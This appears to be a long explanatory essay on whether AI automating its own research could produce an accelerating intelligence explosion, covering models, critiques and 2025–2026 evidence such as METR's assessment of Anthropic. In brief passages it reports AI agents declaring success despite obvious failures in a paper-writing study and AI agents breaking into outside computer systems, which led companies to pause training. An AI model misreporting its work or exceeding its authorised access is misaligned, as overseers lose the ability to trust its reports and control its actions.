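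### How the population loop broke

World population growth peaked at slightly over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and a little over two by the 2020s. Growth slowed even though food production per person rose. More children survived, contraception became easier to obtain, and women gained education and paid work. Many couples chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

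The only change was that higher output no longer led to larger families, and the earlier growth curve gave no indication of this. The population stayed slightly above von Foerster's curve until the mid-1990s, about 30 years after its growth rate began to fall.

Technological progress continued after the loop broke. Income per person in the leading economies kept growing at about 2% a year, partly because a larger share of the population worked in research. Because this growth was no longer accelerating, it would not reach infinity in a finite time.

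The owners of AI systems can decide whether to use each efficiency gain to run more of them, even though the machines themselves will not decide to have fewer children. Suppose a company makes its AI ten times as efficient. It could run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, use the extra capacity to serve customers, or give each AI researcher ten times as much computation to think with. In the last case, which resembles parents spending more on each child, the number of researchers would stay the same, although each might do better work.

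The research equation can be used to calculate how much reinvestment the software loop needs in order to accelerate. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds only s doublings to the research workforce, where s is between 0 and 1. The loop then accelerates only if s times r, the returns to research, is above 1. If r is 1.4, s must be above about 0.71. If a company used half of its doublings for other purposes, its software would still improve, but the improvement would not accelerate on its own.

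Companies now reinvest heavily in AI, but that does not prove they always will. For most of history, people with more food raised more children, but that link later broke. Competition makes a similar break less likely in AI, since a company that stops reinvesting may lose its customers to one that continues, while a couple with two children loses little to neighbours with six. A law or an agreement between companies could remove much of that pressure to reinvest.

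## Speed, efficiency and intelligence as different things

Most models of an intelligence explosion measure the efficiency of AI software, so progress in these models means that the same chips supply more machine labour. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. It resembles the growth of the human population, which for most of history happened without much change in human brains. The argument's conclusion is about intelligence, so supporters need a further step to get from more labour to greater intelligence.

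Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- Speed is how quickly a system completes a given piece of thinking.
- Efficiency is how little computation that thinking takes.
- Intelligence is how wide a range of problems the system can solve, and how well.

Suppose a developer's chips run a million copies of a competent researcher at 100 times human speed. In one year, the copies do 100 million researcher-years of work. With a duplication exponent of 0.5, a million researchers achieve 1,000 times as much as one, and their speed multiplies this by 100. If no work has to wait for experiments, they make progress 100,000 times as fast as one person. Doubling the efficiency would let the developer run two million copies, or a million at 200 times human speed. Either way, each copy could solve only the problems it could already solve given enough time.

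Extra labour can replace intelligence when good answers are rare but easy to check. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a faster version of a program, a million copies of a researcher should find about ten in the time one attempt takes. But they will all fail if the solution depends on an idea that the researcher could never have. In 1999, more than 50,000 people played a chess game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, voting on their side's moves. Strong young players advised them, and they did far better than the average voter would have done alone, but they lost after 62 moves.

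The copies could also use their labour to design a more intelligent successor, so Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound on what might happen. He still sees an important gap in them, because they do not model an intelligence explosion itself. The bound depends on the models' efficiency estimates being right.

### Inside and outside a faster world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter examines what people would notice if thinking became much faster. He defines a speed explosion as a rapid increase in computing resources and an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds, the insiders, and ordinary humans who watch from outside.

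If extra computation speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders notice no change except that the outside world slows down. At 100 times human speed, they live through more than three months in one outside day. The outsiders could record this activity and play it back slowly, but they would fall further behind every day. Eventually they might not recognise it as intelligent, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

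If the extra computation instead creates more insiders, each individual's intelligence stays limited. The society may invent things faster, and it might count as more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubts that adding members would raise the society's intelligence without limit, since larger groups do not reliably make better decisions.

AI researchers are closer to another of his cases, in which thinking speeds up but the environment does not. At 100 times human speed, a training run that lasts a month would feel like more than eight years. They could analyse every earlier result in detail while they waited, so they would probably choose the next experiment better. But they would get much less new information for each year of their own thinking.

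Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. This is plausible for a closed virtual society, but less so for AI research, because developers could test each new model on problems that earlier ones failed to solve. He also thinks an explosion is implausible on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms. If he is right, the software loop alone could not produce one. But he wrote this in early 2012 and did not estimate how far algorithms could improve, so the later estimates of returns to research are better evidence.

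### The ability to design intelligence

For Chalmers, greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, and either kind of explosion could happen without the other. His proportionality thesis, introduced earlier, supplies the step from a more intelligent machine to a better designer of machines. He lists three ways it could fail:

- Intelligence may have an upper limit.
- Each gain may produce a smaller gain in the next generation.
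- More intelligent systems may not be better at designing intelligent systems.

The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only until that type is far beyond human intelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, one of the figures he suggests, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the process takes 49 generations.

In one of his examples, each generation is also twice as fast as the last, so all 49 fit into the four-year series described earlier. If each generation took at least three months, they would take 15 years. The assumed gain in intelligence is the same in both cases, so the thesis alone gives no reason to expect a rapid explosion.

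Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is not obvious that his machines could design anything.

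These are good objections to the example. AI developers can partly avoid the second by training and selecting systems for their ability to do AI research instead of general intelligence. But they would still have to show that this ability keeps rising over many generations, and that other abilities rise with it.

### Intelligence and its setting

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, doubts that a machine could keep raising its intelligence by itself, and in 2017 he published an essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He says in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days* that he questioned the argument for such an explosion partly because it relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. In his view, a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. In his own summary, which Crivello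 reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet names the environment, not the brain, as the current bottleneck on human intelligence.

Chollet also considers science a self-improving system. Scientists build instruments and computers that help later scientists, and their numbers have grown enormously, yet he thinks physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects AI to follow the same pattern, with intelligence rising linearly.

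Yudkowsky wrote *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he co-founded. In it, he addresses Chollet's individual arguments and does not try to prove that an explosion will happen.

One of these arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Chollet infers that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems, because it contains patterns. He gives the example of a rule for predicting coin tosses:

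chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives a 67% chance of heads. It adapts to a coin with any bias, while a rule that always gives 73% works well only for a coin that lands heads about 73% of the time. A person is more general than either rule and would notice if heads and tails alternated. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, even though no method works everywhere.

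Chollet argues that a human brain is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's brain is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answers that people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, so human abilities extend to places where none of our ancestors lived.

Chollet's point about culture is more difficult. He notes that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days, it greatly surpassed players who had inherited centuries of human knowledge about Go. A machine can therefore sometimes do without stored culture, but AlphaGo Zero still needed an environment to learn from, and it played about 4.9 million games in those three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and each game costs almost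 nothing to play. AI research seldom offers such cheap and reliable feedback, so Chollet's point about the environment, which resembles the objection about scarce experiments, remains serious.

The same mind can also achieve more in a different setting. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for instance by using tools. People today can solve far more problems than people could 5,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same. The million copies could accumulate a century's worth of new tools in a year without any copy becoming more intelligent.

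In 2019, Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that Ord describes as capability per unit of input, where the inputs may include data and computation. By this definition, a program that learns the same skills from less data is more intelligent, so some gains in the software loop are gains in intelligence, though running more copies of the same program does not make it more intelligent.

### What exponential hardware has bought

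Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace depends on how progress is measured. Transistor density doubled about 21 times in 43 years. That progress is roughly linear if measured by the number of doublings, but exponential if measured by density itself. The same ambiguity affects Thorstad's main evidence.

Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, performance improved only linearly while the computing power used grew exponentially. He also notes that the number of transistors in a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He asks anyone who believes they have to explain what "intelligence" means here, and why its growth should bring an equal increase in the ability to design machines.

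Ord explains that the result for chess depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. Ignoring draws, a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1 of winning, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow 1.8-fold each year. At 99 points per doubling of computation, the conversion used earlier for the program Stockfish, 1,000 times the computation improves the odds about 300-fold. Measured by odds, performance nearly keeps up with hardware.

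Weather forecasting supports Thorstad better, because each useful step demands exponentially more effort. Small errors in a forecast grow exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecasting requires the initial error to shrink by roughly the same factor. People plan by days, so measuring the improvement on a different scale would not make the benefit any larger.

Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied plausible measures that showed consistent exponential growth. In 2025, METR published one, the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. But Thorstad also asks for evidence of how long fast growth can last. A few years of it would be weak evidence for the claims he is discussing, which are that machines will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within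 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

His objection has less force against the claim that AI will compress years of progress into months, because that claim needs no numerical scale for intelligence. If AI reaches a level in 2028 that it would have reached in 2035 with people alone doing the research, it is seven years early, whether the level is measured as a rating, odds or a percentage. The need for exponentially growing computation does not by itself rule out faster progress, since past progress needed it too. Supporters still have to show that growth in machine labour can overcome rising difficulty and bottlenecks, and nobody can directly observe how fast people alone would have progressed.

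### Measures that reach infinity

The choice of measure can also determine whether progress looks like an explosion. Ord's example is reliability. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of a set of tasks correctly, and this share rises by one percentage point each month.

| Month | Tasks completed correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
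| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The middle and last columns describe the same system, but the middle one shows steady progress to a perfect score, while the last shows growth that becomes infinite on a finite date. Ord calls this infinity a coordinate singularity, a physics term for one that results only from the choice of measure. He notes that METR's measure behaves somewhat like the last column. A system with an infinite score on that measure would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

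Changing to a logarithmic scale is less serious. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date. But a logarithmic scale can obscure acceleration. Ord's earlier example, e^(0.05t²), eventually grows faster than any exponential, while its logarithm, 0.05t², grows as the square of time.

A limit on intelligence raises a similar problem. Hutter observes that in a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, nobody could play better than the known perfect strategy, however fast they thought. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program's score, I, rises steadily towards it. Rescaled as 1/(1−I), the score becomes infinite as the program reaches perfect play, even though its last improvements may be tiny.

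Hutter's formal measure of intelligence averages performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, and it also has a maximum. Nobody knows how close people are to that maximum, so its existence does not settle the argument. If people are far below it, machines could surpass them enormously. Hutter doubts that people are close to it but cannot rule it out. Even a small numerical advantage might matter a great deal when competitors fight over the same resources.

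### Narrow gains and broad gains

Chalmers also states his argument without using the word "intelligence". This version requires a self-improving ability, such as programming, where better programmers can build still better ones. That ability must also be linked to something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The self-improving ability might grow very fast while the linked one barely changes.

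Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2026 model. Narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms, while broad capabilities are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones enter the software loop. Write E for the percentage increase in the speed of algorithmic progress that follows a 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency, including the help from better AI. In the research equation with full automation, E is 1 + λ − β. The two conditions for acceleration are

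algorithmic efficiency: E > 1

broad capabilities: E + s > 1

The superelasticity s measures how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if each further 1% gain in efficiency adds less to broad capabilities than the previous one did.

Suppose E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. Over a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the percentage growth rate of efficiency quadruples, but that of broad capabilities halves. The opposite could also happen. If E is 0.9 and s is 0.2, the growth rate of efficiency halves over the same gain, while that of broad capabilities doubles, perhaps because AI has become reliable enough for many jobs.

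A narrow acceleration is plausible because a computer can often check whether one algorithm is faster than another. A business plan or a lesson is much harder to score, and a developer may lack the data to train AI for such work. Cunningham and colleagues note that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, but they call dividing tasks this way a strong simplification. Mathematics and much of coding are also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration would still affect the economy, and progress in these areas could later spread to other work.

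Customers pay mostly for broad capabilities, so a company whose AI improved only at AI research might gain little extra revenue to buy chips. Its software could still keep improving on the chips it had, in which case economic statistics could show almost none of the acceleration.

The gains could be narrow even within AI research. Suppose two algorithms each use half of the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. A thousandfold improvement in that algorithm makes the whole run only about twice as efficient. Progress would then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

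## Measurements of the loop's strength in 2025 and 2026

AI companies can speed up for many reasons, including bigger budgets, so measuring the software loop requires separating AI's contribution from other causes. The amount of code a company produces is a poor measure of that contribution. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that by mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. But more code does not necessarily mean more progress, and writing code is only part of research. If coding took 30% of a project's time and AI made it instant, the project would finish only 1.4 times as fast.

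Better evidence would be faster progress that researchers can trace to the use of AI rather than to extra chips, staff or money. Even this would show only that AI had sped up research once, not that each improvement was bringing the next one sooner.

### How strong the feedback must be

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each improvement in AI must raise research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. One point is a small step, such as the improvement from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

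Their calculation amounts to following one trip round the software loop:

1. Researchers double algorithmic efficiency. This raises the index by about 4.5 points, judging by how scores have risen with training computation.
2. The better AI makes research more productive, by an unknown percentage for each point.
3. The extra research improves the algorithms again. With returns to research (r) of 1, doubling research effort doubles efficiency.

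The loop sustains itself if the trip ends with at least another doubling. The 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity, which takes about 15% per point. (The 15% assumes continuous compounding. As an ordinary percentage, it is nearer 17%.)

The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by 48%, so each pass through the loop produces only 0.56 of a doubling. Meeting the threshold of one full doubling per pass would have required a nearly twelvefold productivity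 gain over the same 16 points.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026, but calls its later data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

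Even if the fourfold figure were accurate, it would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs chips for experiments. If human work has a weight of one-third, as salaries at AI companies suggest, and the elasticity of substitution between human work and chips is 1, making people four times as productive raises research output only 1.6-fold. This is equivalent to 3% per point, about a fifth of the threshold.

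An error in r could change the answer in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The table keeps research effort tripling each year and varies the growth in algorithmic efficiency across estimates that they cite.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
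|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% would already be enough. But if research effort has also grown much faster than threefold, r is lower than the table shows and the threshold is higher.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

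They also suggest an approach that doesn't depend on surveys. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget spent on running AI shows how much AI contributes. Older estimates imply that one extra index point is worth as much as having roughly 15–30% more AI workers. Running AI workers for research would then have to take up at least half of all research spending to meet the threshold. No company publishes this share. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the fraction of its research computation used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the fraction must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anywhere from tiny to very large.

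### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR collected the most detailed outside evidence during an 11-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its researchers studied test scores for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR thinks that, in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conclusions at length. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the result depends heavily on the method.

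| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure with other companies' models could mean that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals. It could also reflect missing data, because METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models but probably not for its rivals'.

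METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. If so, software progress sped up even more than overall progress. By the estimates used earlier, computation supplied 2.2 of the 3.8 doublings a year and algorithms supplied 1.6. If the overall pace doubled to 7.6 while computation still supplied 2.2, better software and data would have to supply 5.4, about 3.4 times as many as before. If the overall pace rose only 1.4-fold, software progress would have roughly doubled.

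METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. METR also considered other explanations, such as a hiring spree, a large supply of new data or a research breakthrough. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

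Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. Those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. A few months earlier, they had reported half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had already criticised similar evidence in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, objecting to a staff survey's sample size, framing and lack of detailed questions.

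A twelvefold gain for employees can be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace, because it raises research output only about 2.3-fold if human work has a weight of one-third. The recent doubling in reported productivity is more relevant to the loop, because it would meet the 15% threshold if the two models were no more than 4.5 index points apart. But that gap is not public, and the one-third weight would shrink the effect on research.

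The benchmark trend alone is weak evidence that the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role. By October 2026, METR thought AI was the main cause. If the pace was roughly constant in between, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other causes faded. That could have happened, but a one-off speed-up would also produce a single increase in pace followed by steady progress.

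METR is concerned about the future partly because it found no clear sign that bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computation for training and experiments would prevent further progress within 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, so it is not confident that it found them all.

Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed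 with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

METR also acknowledges that it could be overstating the acceleration. Chan and Huamani mention two of its reasons in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*: the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. However, Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not anticipated substantial acceleration, so the finding does not seem to merely reflect what they expected.

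### Why Anthropic reported less than a doubling

Anthropic's earlier statements seem to conflict with METR's estimate. In August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

The first statement was a close call. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July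 posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the company's warning threshold.

The difference matters because the threshold triggers stronger safety measures. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic considers the threshold met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly the reason. AI does not have to cause the whole doubling, so the company could meet the threshold even if AI had made progress only 1.7 times as fast.

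Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its share-sale documents, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The 26% is the share of the work that Claude directs under human supervision, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of research tasks in unlimited quantities and nothing else changed, the weakest-link formula would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 times with an elasticity of substitution of 0, or 1.8 times with an elasticity of 0.5. A doubling would therefore also require AI to help with work that people lead. Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration did come from such help.

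Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so errors in those ratings could affect the trend, but the rise from under 1% to 26% is too large for small rating errors to explain. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the same data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for this forecast, especially because the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

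### Ramez Naam's sceptical estimate

In September 2026, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it was to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already improving AI and expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but he claims that diminishing returns still outweigh the feedback.

The adjustment above for the cost of experiments gives a similar figure. If each index point raises research output by 3%, the loop would need to be about five times stronger to reach the threshold. Naam's lower estimate therefore seems reasonable if people and computation both matter and surveys do not understate AI's help. But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r. If r is 2.1, 3% would be about two-fifths of what is needed.

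Naam also compares benchmark scores with records of real work. OpenAI recorded how often its models completed research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes. The result for July 2026 was similar to the average for January through July.

The benchmarks would suggest that models can handle much longer tasks. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a gain of five index points doubles the length of task a model can handle. Naam infers from this that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra can handle tasks of about four and 11 hours, respectively. Four hours is 16 times the length in OpenAI's own records.

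He acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. METR's tasks have clear instructions and scores, while a request at work may leave out information that only colleagues know. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks, which would keep the success rate flat even as the models improved. This could explain why OpenAI's records show no clear progress during a year of rapid gains on benchmarks.

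A more serious problem with Naam's argument is that the loop can get stronger without full autonomy. An AI that needs help every 15 minutes may still save a researcher many hours. Naam points out that Anthropic's figures show no research tasks that AI completed entirely by itself, but METR found a likely doubling of progress under much the same conditions. His evidence therefore supports the claim that AI cannot yet replace researchers better than the claim that it barely speeds them up.

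OpenAI has also set a modest standard for automation. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Naam's multiple can also make the threshold seem further away than it is. If the loop's strength doubled every year, a fivefold gap would close in about 2.3 years and a tenfold gap in about 3.3. Nobody has measured the strength consistently enough to know whether it is rising that quickly. Naam calls for better data, and he wrote before METR published its assessment.

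### The public trends

The Epoch index has risen fast, but its recent pace has been fairly steady. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Growth in computation and improvements in algorithms can explain this without any recent acceleration. Together they have supplied 3.8 doublings a year, which at 4.5 index points per doubling would raise the score by about 17 points a year.

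Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, in which the best scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. AI agents were doing little research at that time, so the rate of progress can nearly double without them causing it. This is why METR's evidence about other explanations matters so much.

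Mowshowitz says someone who looks only at public models could still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. Anthropic's unreleased models weaken that argument. He reports that adding the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If companies keep their best models private for longer, the public index will fall further behind the progress that matters for the software loop.

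*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early-2026 update, estimates that METR's task lengths now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four. Under Epoch AI's rule that five index points correspond to one doubling of task length, a rise of 15 points a year would imply eightfold annual growth, so the two measures broadly agree.

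The commentary predicts that this pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of companies' computation. A company can raise reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of its training computation in a year, but it can make another tenfold increase at most once. Part of the recent speed-up in the growth of task length would then be temporary, whatever happens to AI's contribution to research.

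METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. This makes it hard to tell from task lengths whether growth has accelerated again. The problem of scale described earlier also applies, since steady gains in index points correspond to exponential growth in task length.

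### Tests of AI researchers

Tests on research tasks show more clearly which parts of the loop AI can run. AI does best when it can try many changes and a computer can score each one. In tests that METR published in late 2024, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high when both had 32 hours. According to company documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, by 2026 models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on such problems, but had low success rates on complex debugging.

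This is substantial progress on the well-defined part of research. But AI agents may quickly find the improvements within their reach and then gain little from more time. Cunningham and colleagues say researchers have widely observed this pattern informally. An agent's score after 40 hours therefore doesn't show what it would achieve in 400.

Research ideas are harder to test because someone has to carry them out. In a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, expert reviewers rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. The team then asked 43 experts to carry out ideas from both groups. After reviewers saw the results, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, which removed the AI's earlier advantage. Tests that judge ideas before anyone carries them out may therefore overstate AI's value for research.

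In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra had a group of AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from idea to finished text. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failures, and they often chose poor experiments. Four attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and newer models may do better. But these weaknesses would matter in a loop that ran without people to catch the mistakes.

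Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly by comparing Claude's decisions in AI research with those of its staff. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The improvement matters if it carries over to real projects, because choosing what to investigate is one of the tasks most likely to hold back automated research. But the comparison covers individual decisions, while a research programme depends on a long series of them, and it often takes months to learn whether a choice was right.

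### Pauses in training and release

Companies also deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside computer systems. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models close to release for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in an August post that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

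Pauses like these make observed progress a poor guide to how fast AI could advance without them. The time lost directly may be small, since two weeks is only 4% of a year. A cancelled release affects public measures more, because the model never appears in them even though its developer has built it and learned from it.

Calls for a broader slowdown had no obvious effect on METR's results. On 12 September, about four weeks into METR's 11-week investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow the pace of improvement. METR still estimated that in October Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate, although decisions made in September could take months to affect the scores of finished models.

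OpenAI's September pause could provide unusually direct evidence about the loop. It covered both training and the use of the company's most capable models with tools, which is how AI agents do much of their research work. OpenAI kept its researchers and chips, so if it published how much its remaining research slowed, outsiders could estimate how much the agents had been contributing, after allowing for the experiments that the pause also stopped.
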